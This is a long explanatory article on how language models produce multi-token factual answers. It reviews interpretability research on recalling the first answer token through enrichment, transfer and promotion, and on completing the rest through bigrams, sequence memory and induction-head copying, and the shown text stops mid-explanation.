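# How language models produce factual answers several tokens long: recalling the first token and completing the rest

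## What does it mean to recall a fact and then complete it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Given the prompt "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a model that learned the fact in training will usually continue with "New York City". The prompt does not contain the answer, so the model has to get it from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Much of the research on this process examines only how the model produces the first piece of the answer, "New", and not how it then produces "York" and "City".

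On one account, the model does two different jobs. It first recalls "New", then completes the name by simpler means. For instance, it may predict "York" because "York" often follows "New" or because the full name appears earlier in the text. Recall means retrieving an answer from knowledge in the weights, using the subject (the entity the question is about, here the Statue of Liberty) and the relation (the property in question, here its location). Completion means predicting the next piece mainly from the pieces of the answer already there.

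The difference matters in this example. The statue's island lies in New Jersey's waters, so "New Jersey" is a plausible wrong answer, and it also starts with "New". Explaining why the model wrote "New" therefore doesn't explain why it wrote "New York City".

### Tokens

Before text reaches a language model's network, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The splits can look arbitrary. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside models, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B. In an example from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7b's tokenizer cuts "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026), the source of the Statue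 of Liberty prompt, treats "New York City" as three tokens and "Washington D.C." as five, two of them full stops.

A multi-token answer is one that the model's tokenizer splits into two or more tokens, so whether an answer is multi-token depends partly on the tokenizer. *SuperBPE* (2025) describes a tokenizer that learns common word sequences as single tokens. A model with such a tokenizer could in principle produce "New York City" in one step.

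With ordinary tokenizers, answers are usually more than one token long. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Tip of the Tongue* that only about a tenth of the questions in three English trivia and search-query benchmarks had a one-token answer. Using the Pythia models' tokenizer, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* that 87% of the names in a standard collection of news text take two or more tokens, and that the median is three.

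The network produces one token per run. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one, often the most probable. The software then appends that token to the input and runs the network again. In the first run, the input is "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and the output is "New". In the second, the input is "The Statue of Liberty is located in New" and the output is "York". The answer prefix consists of the answer tokens already in the input at a given step. In a plain prompt like this one, nothing distinguishes them from words the user typed.

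### The probability of a whole answer

Write $q$ for the question and $y_1, y_2, y_3$ for the three answer tokens. The chain rule of probability gives

$$p(y_1, y_2, y_3 \mid q) = p(y_1 \mid q)\; p(y_2 \mid q, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid q, y_1, y_2).$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, state the same rule for a response of any length. They point out that the network outputs only the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is defined as the product of these probabilities.

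The numbers in the following table are invented. The last column gives each token's surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, because logarithms turn the product into a sum.

| Next token | Text already present | Probability (invented) | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | question | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| York | question, "New" | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| City | question, "New York" | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Whole answer | question | 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.456 | 1.13 |

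"New" accounts for about 65% of the total surprisal. If the model gave "New" a probability of 1, the probability of the whole answer would rise from 0.456 to 0.76. Doing the same for "York" would raise it only to 0.48.

A factor can be below 1 even when the model knows the answer. After "New York", the model may put the other 0.20 on a full stop or a comma, and "New York" is also a correct answer. A low factor can also be followed by a high one. A model could give "New" a probability of 0.01 and still give "York" 0.95 once "New" is in place.

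The 0.95 is conditional on both the question and "New", and the chain rule does not show how much each contributes. The model might reach 0.95 from "New" alone, or it might also need the question's mention of the Statue of Liberty to rule out "Jersey".

Real models show the pattern in the table. Sok and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens, at each position of the answers that Llama-3.1 8B gave to trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply after it. The drop alone is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the start of a name always narrows what can follow. The stronger evidence is that first-token entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. They infer that the model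 selects an answer at the first token and then completes it under strong constraint from the prefix. This is close to the recall-and-completion account, but it is inferred from the model's outputs, which cannot show which parts of the network produced the answer.

### Inside the network

The network is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7b. At every token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds two contributions to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

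$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. The term $m$ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at its own position. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

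Attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, so appending "New" to the prompt doesn't change the vectors computed at the prompt's positions. When the model predicts "York", attention at the position of "New" can still draw on whatever the layers assembled at "Liberty", including anything that helped produce "New". The question remains available at every step, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses it at later steps.

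The starting point does change. The model predicts "New" starting from the vector for the word "in", which carries almost no hint about the answer, and then predicts "York" starting from the vector for "New", which carries a strong hint.

### Tools for looking inside

Some methods observe the model's internal states and others interfere with them. A lens is an observational method that decodes a next-token prediction from an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the unembedding step directly to that layer's vector. The tuned lens first passes the vector through a learned correction, $A_l h^{(l)} + b_l$, which makes early layers easier to read. A lens shows what can be decoded at a layer, but later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token. Lincroft and colleagues also warn that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

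In activation patching, an experimenter replaces a model's internal state with one from another run and measures how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues take a state from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and place it in a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". Each run yields one token, so each result concerns only that token.

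Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced. They run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, run it again with random noise on the subject's tokens so that the model no longer predicts "Seattle", and then repeat the noisy run with a single state restored to its value from the normal run. The restored state's indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the run with the restoration minus its probability in the noisy run without it. Usage varies, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing as another name for activation patching.

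Attribution assigns credit for an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which credits input tokens, from component attribution, which credits parts of the model. Multi-token answers make attribution harder because every generated token is both an output and an input. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, therefore separates two ways to attribute an answer such as "New York". One lets "New" share the credit for "York", and the other holds "New" fixed and divides the credit among only the words of the question. The two can give very different results for the same prediction.

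Teacher forcing means feeding the model the correct earlier tokens instead of the ones it would have produced. Developers normally train language models this way. Experimenters also use it to measure one of the later factors in the chain rule, for example, by supplying "New" and reading off the probability of "York". A high probability shows that the model can continue a correct start, but the model might still never produce that start on its own.

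### Three claims in one account

The account contains three claims.

1. The first answer token needs recall.
2. Later answer tokens need less recall than the first.
3. Different components of the model produce the later tokens.

These claims are easy to confuse, but any one of them could be true while another is false. For example, later tokens might need less recall but still be produced by the same attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) and the same MLPs. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that later answer tokens become readable at shallower layers than the first one, and they describe these later tokens as "conditionally easier to predict given the first token". This supports the claim that later tokens need less recall, but it doesn't show that different components produce them.

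Conversely, a separate set of components could produce "York" by retrieving a second fact about the statue from the weights. The second token would then require as much recall as the first, even though different components produced it. Even the first token does not always require recall. If a question asks for a Californian city, "San" is a decent guess without any knowledge of the subject.

The way models are trained is one reason to expect later tokens to depend on the prefix. Teacher forcing always gives the model the correct prefix, so the model can learn shortcuts that use it. Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with star-shaped graphs, in which several arms lead out from a start node and the goal lies at the end of one arm. Only the first step requires working out the right arm, since each later node follows from the one before it. The models learned to follow an arm but not to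 choose the right one. This is an analogy for factual answers, because the task involved no stored facts and Bachmann and Nagarajan tie the failure to tasks that require looking ahead.

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, give direct evidence for separate components in a toy setting. They trained small models to resume labelled number sequences after an interruption, and found completely distinct circuits for the first and second elements after the label. These models were recalling sequences from earlier in their input, so the result doesn't directly show how models recall facts stored in their weights.

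Getting the first token right also does not guarantee that the rest of the answer will be correct. *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026), a different paper from that of Sok and colleagues, reports an experiment on questions that models had answered wrongly. Editing the internal state at the first decoding step recovered the expected first token in 82.7–92.5% of these failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5–38.0%. The experiment edited the state only at that step, so a different intervention might do better. Still, scoring only the first token would have greatly overstated the edit's success.

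### Reading a name and writing one

"Statue of Liberty" is itself a name of several tokens, and a lot of research on multi-token names explains how a model reads such names when they are subjects. The recall-and-completion account is instead about how a model writes a multi-token name.

The evidence is fairly consistent that when a model reads a name several tokens long, it combines them into a single representation at the last token. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced this process in Pythia 2.8B for 1,500 athletes in *Fact Finding*. The first two attention layers bring the parts of the name together, and the next few MLPs turn them into a representation from which the athlete's sport can be read. Nanda and colleagues call this representation a "multi-token embedding" because the athlete's name spans several tokens, though the answer is just "basketball", "baseball" or "football".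 Meng and colleagues likewise found the decisive MLP states at the last token of the subject, such as "Space Needle", but this finding doesn't show how a model spells out a long answer.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) examines the assembly step most closely. Across twelve models, attention passes a signal from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and an MLP combines the two. The method compares a split word with the same word as a single token, so it excludes anything that always takes several tokens, as "New York City" does with most tokenizers.

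To write a name or word several tokens long, a model has to turn one representation into a series of tokens, the reverse of reading. Results about reading don't explain how it does this, and if anything make it more puzzling. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover nearby tokens from a model's internal states, and found that at the last token of a name, information about the name's own tokens fades within the early layers. So whatever represents "Star Wars" at that point is not plainly a stored spelling. Feucht and colleagues also cite earlier work on late-layer neurons that seem to convert internal representations back into tokens, for example by making "rag" more likely after "st" when the model is writing "straggler".

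Morand and colleagues come closest to connecting the two directions. They took the internal state at the last token of a name and tested whether the model could write out the whole name from that state, with the help of a learned prompt vector. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, so a single state can often hold enough information to write a full name. The figure was only 9% for random three-token sequences, which suggests the ability is largely specific to names. A name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length in tokens. When the model could also see the original passage and copy from it, the best result rose to 93%. But in these tests, the state came from a model that had just processed the name. A model answering the question about the Statue of Liberty hasn't processed "New York City", and may or may not have built a comparable state for it by the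 time it writes "New".

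## How does a model retrieve the first token of an answer?

To complete "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the network must give "New" a high score at the position of the last word, "in". The standard account of how it does this has three steps.

1. **Enrichment.** In the early and middle layers, MLPs at the last token of the subject, "Liberty", add information about the statue to the vector at that position.
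2. **Transfer.** Attention carries the relation to the last position, and later carries information from the subject there too.
3. **Promotion.** Attention heads and MLPs at the last position raise the score of "New" above the scores of other tokens.

This account comes mainly from Meng and colleagues and from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). Both studies tested GPT models on English prompts and measured only the next token, which might be just "Wash" when the answer was "Washington". The statue is only an illustration, and the experiments used many other facts.

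### Enrichment at the subject

Attention never uses later positions, so the vector at "Liberty" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the statue's location, sculptor or height. A model can handle this by retrieving many facts about the subject at once and selecting among them later.

Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and can attend in both directions, don't have this problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which attention in the first layer mixed the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. Letting the subject tokens attend only to the relation's words preserved 84% of that layer's effect.

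Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last subject token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, near the end of the network. The researchers inferred that the middle MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

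Geva and colleagues looked at what the subject's vector contains. They took about 1,200 correctly answered prompts for each of two models, the same 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and kept the 50 top-ranked tokens. They then left out common words and measured the share of tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark".

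Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token cut the share by about 88% in GPT-2, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that early MLPs do most of the enrichment in these models. The measure is imprecise, though, because a word can occur in an article about a subject without being the answer to any question about it.

More recent work suggests that enrichment takes several steps. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, ask which layers a model needs at the subject. For example, given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first find the earliest layer after which they can freeze the vector at the name and still get "German". They then try to skip layers below that point by feeding the name's vector directly into a later layer and filling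 the gap with states from a run about Bill Gates. If the answer is still "German", the model didn't need the skipped layers.

In the paper's illustration, layers 4 and 8 are enough to retrieve the statue's location. Across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one backup route, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. So no single layer holds the statue's location in any simple sense, and disabling a layer can make its normal role look smaller than it is, because another route may take over.

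### The relation arrives before the answer

The information the model has assembled at "Liberty" must still reach "in", the last position. Geva and colleagues tested this transfer with attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to chosen earlier positions. They blocked several adjacent layers at a time (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J) because information can otherwise pass through a neighbouring layer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers. In the statue prompt, then, "in" would receive information about the relation first and information from "Liberty" later.

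In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) used activation patching to measure the delay in four models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered capitals, languages, chemical symbols and five kinds of word transformation, such as plurals and past tenses. Each experiment copied the vector at the last position of a donor prompt to the same position in a receiver prompt, here "The capital of France is".

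- To test for the relation, the donor is "The official language of France is". The transfer succeeds if the receiver now produces "French".
- To test for the entity (Agarwal's term for the subject), the donor is "The capital of Japan is". The transfer succeeds if the receiver now produces "Tokyo".

The onset is the first tested layer at which the success rate exceeds 40% and stays above it at the next tested layer.

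| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The relation therefore starts to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity does. Agarwal tested every second layer, so a gap of 10 layers covers five tested steps. The gap also depends on the threshold, shrinking to 4–10 layers at 50% and growing to 10–20 at 20%. The order is a much more reliable finding than the size of the gap, because the relation comes first in every model at all four thresholds tried.

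In the relation test, "French" is also the donor's own answer, so the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of transferring the relation. Agarwal checked this with the donor "The official language of Japan is". With this donor, the patched model would answer "Japanese" if the patch copied the answer and "French" if it transferred only the relation. At the layer where relation transfer worked best in each model, 79–86% of patches transferred the relation alone and at most 11% copied the donor's answer.

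Agarwal replaced the model's state at the position of "France" with its state for "Japan". In early and middle layers, this patch switched the answer in 90–100% of cases, while patching the last position switched it in about 2.4%. In late layers, the pattern reversed. Agarwal concludes that the delay lies in routing the information to the last position, since it is available at the entity's position from the start.

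That conclusion needs some care. Replacing the earliest state at "France" with the one for "Japan" amounts to swapping the word in the prompt, so early success shows that the model has the country's name there, but not that it has already looked up "Tokyo". Late success at the last position is ambiguous too, because the transferred vector may contain the answer "Tokyo" and little about Japan, in which case "entity onset" would be the point at which the answer arrives.

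All of Agarwal's templates also name the relation before the entity, while the statue prompt names the entity first. Geva and colleagues reported the same order of arrival for different word orders, so the order is probably the same for the statue prompt, though the layer numbers may differ.

### Several contributions add up to the answer

By the time attention reads the vector at "Liberty", that vector may support "New", "copper", "French" and many other tokens, so some part of the model has to select the location.

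Geva and colleagues read each attention layer's contribution to the last position through the lens. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one layer's contribution had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer usually ranked low in the subject's vector at that point, about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than pass along the top-ranked token. Attention also relied on the enriched subject. When they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, the rate at which attention extracted the answer fell by up to half.

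Attention may store some of the facts itself, as well as moving facts stored in the MLPs. In 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked a token of the subject to the answer.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, gave a fuller account of the promotion step. Their method, direct logit attribution, divides a token's score among the components that add to the residual stream. If $c_k$ is the contribution of component $k$ and $u_t$ is the unembedding vector for token $t$, then, apart from a rescaling step, the token's score is

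$$s_t \approx \sum_k u_t \cdot c_k.$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution for or against the token. They split each attention head's term further by which earlier words the head attended to, and found four kinds of contributor at the last position.

- Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, sometimes regardless of the question. One still pushed "basketball" noticeably on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
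- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLPs promote many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

Only the correct answer gets support from both the subject and the relation. The following scores for the statue are invented, and the probabilities are calculated as if these three tokens were the only candidates.

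| Token | Push from subject | Push from relation | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.84 |
| copper | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |

The subject's contribution alone would leave "New" and "copper" tied at 0.49, and the relation's alone would leave "New" and "Paris" tied at 0.47. "New" comes out ahead only when the two are combined. Many place names begin with "New", so part of its support could be unrelated to the statue.

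The additive account rests mainly on one model, Pythia-2.8B, and a small hand-written set of facts. Chughtai and colleagues counted a fact as known if the correct token was among the top ten. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found support for the account in newer models. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, they studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on facts that change over time. A typical prompt is "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where changing the year to 2020 changes the club.

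The date comes before the subject here, so it can influence enrichment, and Niwa and colleagues found that it does. They copied the vector at the last subject token from a run with one year into a run with another. This raised the score of the first year's answer, lowered the score of the second year's, and left the scores for other years almost unchanged. A general "2010" adjustment estimated from other subjects reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the subject.

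The model also uses a direct route, in which the last position attends to the date itself and late MLPs turn that signal into a preference for the right answer. The effects of the two routes add up, and the model uses both on most prompts. In this task the late MLPs help choose between candidates, a more selective role than Chughtai and colleagues observed.

### How much the picture varies

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dispute the division of labour that Meng and colleagues inferred from causal traces, in which MLPs act early at the subject and attention acts late at the end of the prompt. The division disappeared when Niu, Liu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement, and many traces of facts lacked it too. They also argue that MLP weights store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. That distinction matters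 less than the inconsistent traces for explaining how "New" gets its score, because a pattern linking the statue to "New" still has to come from the weights.

Rewording a prompt can change the layer that causal tracing identifies. In a test reported in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing model knowledge, causal tracing placed "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A third wording gave layer 12. The first two prompts both open with "The Eiffel Tower", so a left-to-right model produces identical vectors at those words. Apart from measurement noise, the shift from 16 to 20 must therefore come from how later positions use those vectors, which makes a peak in a causal trace a poor guide to the layer where a model stores a fact.

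Model families also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. Restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect in most GPT and Llama models, while restoring early attention had the largest effect in Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen. A second test conflicted with the Qwen result. It restored a subject state, held selected modules at their noise-damaged values, and measured how much of the benefit disappeared. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, holding the attention layer that had seemed most important at its damaged values removed 8% of the benefit, while doing the same to the corresponding MLP layer removed 84%.

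Choe and colleagues suspect that information can travel around a blocked attention layer. They trust a third test more, which switched modules off and again showed a large role for early attention. But the results would also be consistent if early attention supplied something that the MLPs then needed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points towards a shared role. It found a primary early MLP site at the last subject token in all four models it traced, and a secondary contribution from early attention in Qwen. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the early subject site and the late final-position site in every language model it tested, with both MLPs and attention active at each.

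Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP into several "experts" and use only some of them for a given token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) found that one expert in Qwen3 had a specific effect on recall, while in Mixtral only the whole set of active experts did.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan et al., 2024) extended the tests to multilingual models and to languages including Spanish, Russian and Arabic. The early MLP site appeared in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English. Late MLPs also contributed more than in GPT-2. In XGLM and EuroLLM, they extracted the answer themselves for most languages, although attention still dominated extraction for English.

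Fierro and colleagues also patched the last position with vectors from English prompts to find out when the output language enters. When they patched middle-layer vectors from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about France's official language, the models tended to give the capital in Spanish, "París", so the patch had transferred the relation without the language. When they patched vectors from somewhat later layers of the same English prompt into a Spanish question about Germany's capital, the models tended to give the English "Berlin", so the vector now carried the language but not yet the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the last position first, then the language, then the answer. If the same pattern holds, English and Spanish prompts about the statue would share much of the processing at the subject, and the models would choose between "New" and "Nueva" only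 shortly before the answer reaches the last position.

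## What can complete an answer once it has begun?

After the model answers the statue prompt with "New", it still has to produce "York", which it could do in at least three ways.

In bigram prediction, the model predicts the next token from the current token alone. "York" gets a high score because it often follows "New" in training text. In sequence memory, the model has stored a run of several tokens or a representation of the whole name, and uses it to produce the remaining tokens. In copying, attention heads repeat a name that already appears in the prompt. These mechanisms should succeed and fail on different names.

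| Route | What it uses | Well-known name, absent from the prompt | Made-up name, present in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram prediction | The current token | Works if the right next token is also the usual one | Usually fails |
| Sequence memory | Several earlier tokens, or a stored representation of the name | Works if training covered the name well | Usually fails |
| Copying | An earlier occurrence of the name | Contributes nothing | Works |

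Changing the question also distinguishes between bigram prediction, memory of short token sequences, and a representation of the whole name. The first two give the same next-token probabilities after "The Statue of Liberty is located in New" and "Wellington is located in New", because the last few words are identical. A representation of the whole name would give different probabilities, because the question determines which name the model recalls before it starts writing. The model then needs the question to select the name but not to spell it out, so the line between recall and completion is less clear.

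Research has shown that these routes exist in language models, but the experiments mostly used ordinary text, random tokens or word lists, so they don't show that models use the routes for factual answers. Showing this requires other evidence, such as layer-by-layer readings of later answer tokens and measurements of how much the question adds to each one.

### Bigram prediction

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens. The simplest way to estimate a bigram probability is to count:

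$$p(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) = \frac{\text{times "York" follows "New"}}{\text{times "New" occurs}}.$$

How useful this is depends on how many different tokens follow the current one. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Leonardo" into "Leon" and "ardo". The counts below are invented.

| Current token | Next token in 1,000 occurrences (invented) |
|---|---|
| Leon | "ardo" 800, all others 200 |
| New | "York" 350, "Zealand" 100, "Jersey" 80, all others 470 |

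With these counts, a bigram is enough to get from "Leon" to "ardo". It works whether the question is who painted the Mona Lisa or who played Jack in *Titanic*, since both answers start with the same two tokens. The bigram would fail on "Leon Trotsky", but it would be right most of the time.

Bigram statistics alone are not enough to complete an answer that begins with "New". "York" is the most common next token, so a model that used only bigrams and always picked the top token would answer the statue question correctly, but it would also output "New York" as the location of Wellington. The probability of "York" is therefore more informative than whether it is the top token. If its bigram probability is 0.35 and the model gives it 0.95, something other than the bigram must have raised the probability.

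A bigram can also work at one step and fail at the next. After the "ardo" in "Leonardo", the painter's name continues with "da" and the actor's with "DiCaprio", so "ardo" alone doesn't determine the next token.

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can learn bigrams very easily. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start from a transformer with no layers at all. It turns the current token $t$ into a vector with the embedding matrix $W_E$, then immediately turns that vector into scores with the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

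$$\text{scores} = W_U W_E\, t.$$

A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current token alone, so at best it can approximate bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another. Every larger transformer contains the same direct path, because the residual stream carries the current token's starting vector to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path often covers bigrams that no general grammatical rule would predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

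In real models, the direct path isn't enough. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for the smallest set of weights that still makes bigram predictions. They froze the weights and trained a mask $M$, with one value per weight, that determines whether to keep the weight or set it to zero. The mask minimises

$$\text{Loss}(M) = \text{CrossEntropy}(p_{\text{bigram}}, p_M) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M\rVert_1}{|M|}.$$

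The first term is low when the masked model's predictions $p_M$ match the bigram probabilities. The second term is the share of weights kept, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalise a large share. Each mask value starts at 0.5, and the procedure gradually pushes it to 0 or 1. The weights that remain form the bigram subnetwork. The mask does not apply to the embedding and unembedding weights, so the shares below exclude them.

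To measure the match, Chang and Bergen correlated the surprisal that each network assigns to tokens with the surprisal from bigram probabilities.

| Model | Weights in subnetwork | Share of weights | Correlation with bigrams, subnetwork | Correlation with bigrams, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 7.2 million | 8.5% | 0.953 | 0.690 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.9 million | 1.1% | 0.952 | 0.624 |
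| GPT-2 large | 0.7 million | 0.10% | 0.946 | 0.583 |
| Pythia 1B | 1.4 million | 0.17% | 0.959 | 0.632 |

The share is below 0.2% only in the two larger models. The largest model tested was Pythia 1B, which has about a billion parameters. Performance levelled off at roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size, so the share might be even smaller in today's much larger models, but that is an extrapolation.

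The first MLP layer holds more of the subnetwork than any other layer, which fits how much the first layer changes the vectors passing through it. Chang and Bergen measured how far they would have to rotate a vector to turn it into the model's final-layer output. In GPT-2 large, the typical rotation fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees across the first layer, and the subnetwork reproduced much of this shift. So at the position of "New", the network could begin to favour "York", "Zealand" and "Jersey" almost at once. The subnetwork also extends to other layers, and by the end of training, 18% of its weights in Pythia 1B were in attention layers.

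Chang and Bergen then removed the subnetwork from the full model. This hurt prediction about as much as removing a slightly larger set of weights selected to preserve the model's own predictions. Removing a random set of the same size and layout had almost no effect. When asked to continue "This is a sentence that", GPT-2 large without its bigram subnetwork produced only line breaks. The subnetwork alone produced text such as "the best way to be the best to the same time", in which neighbouring words fit together but the whole makes no sense.

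The ablation shows that the models depend heavily on these weights. It gives less evidence about what produces "York" in particular, because removing the weights damages everything the models write, including any answer that other components produce from the subnetwork's output.

It's also unclear how much bigram knowledge the subnetwork contains. Chang and Bergen gave Pythia 1B random layers but kept its trained embeddings. When they did not penalise subnetwork size, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the fully trained model. Much of the information must therefore be in the embeddings. But the embeddings and unembeddings with no layers between them reached only 0.628, so the layers contribute something. Chang and Bergen also do not claim that a full model first makes a bigram prediction and then refines it.

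The subnetwork persists through training. In Pythia 1B, its predictions were closest to bigrams around step 4,000 of 143,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's were. After that, a subnetwork of the same size matched bigrams slightly less well. Chang and Bergen suggest the model may partly reuse the subnetwork's weights for more complex predictions.

### Memory of longer sequences and whole names

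A model could also store longer runs of tokens. An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, and an n-gram predictor uses the last $n-1$ tokens to predict the next one. Longer runs would help predict "City", because "York" alone could mean the English city, while "New York" makes "City" much more likely. They would help less with "York", because the only answer token before it is "New", and many place names could follow "is located in New".

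N-gram statistics can predict much of what models write. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built rules for predicting the next token from the n-grams in training data. The rules agreed with the model's top prediction 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. This doesn't show that the model looks up stored n-grams, since it could reach the same predictions in another way. The tokens of a factual answer could also be among the 32% of Wikipedia predictions that the rules didn't match.

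A representation of the whole name would help a model produce both "York" and "City". When Morand and colleagues had models write out names from a single internal state, the wrong attempts were usually close in meaning to the right name. That suggests the state holds information about what the name refers to, not just its tokens.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, ran a similar test on words that the tokenizer splits, without training a special prompt. They took the internal state at a word's last token and put it where the word would go in an instruction to repeat the word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out all of the word's tokens in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state produced the full word. Whole-word memory therefore seems to cover most split words, but far from all.

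These results may carry over to names. Feucht and colleagues saw token information fade in both names and split words such as "northeastern", and suspect models process the two in similar ways.

Kaplan and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to the task of writing an answer. They added whole words to the model's vocabulary as single entries, for both input and output, without changing any existing parameters. The model used the new entries when generating text, and its overall performance stayed about the same. This suggests that just before the model writes the first piece of a word, its internal state can already favour that word over others that start the same way. If the same is true of names, the state that produces "New" could already favour "New York City" over "New Zealand".

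### Copying with induction heads

Suppose the prompt is "New York City has many ferries. The Statue of Liberty is located in". The model can complete the answer by copying from the prompt. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head, discovered by Elhage and colleagues. It is an attention head that copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, and it relies on a second head in an earlier layer. Once the model has written "New", the two heads work as follows.

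1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the vector. The vector at "York" then records that the token before it was "New".
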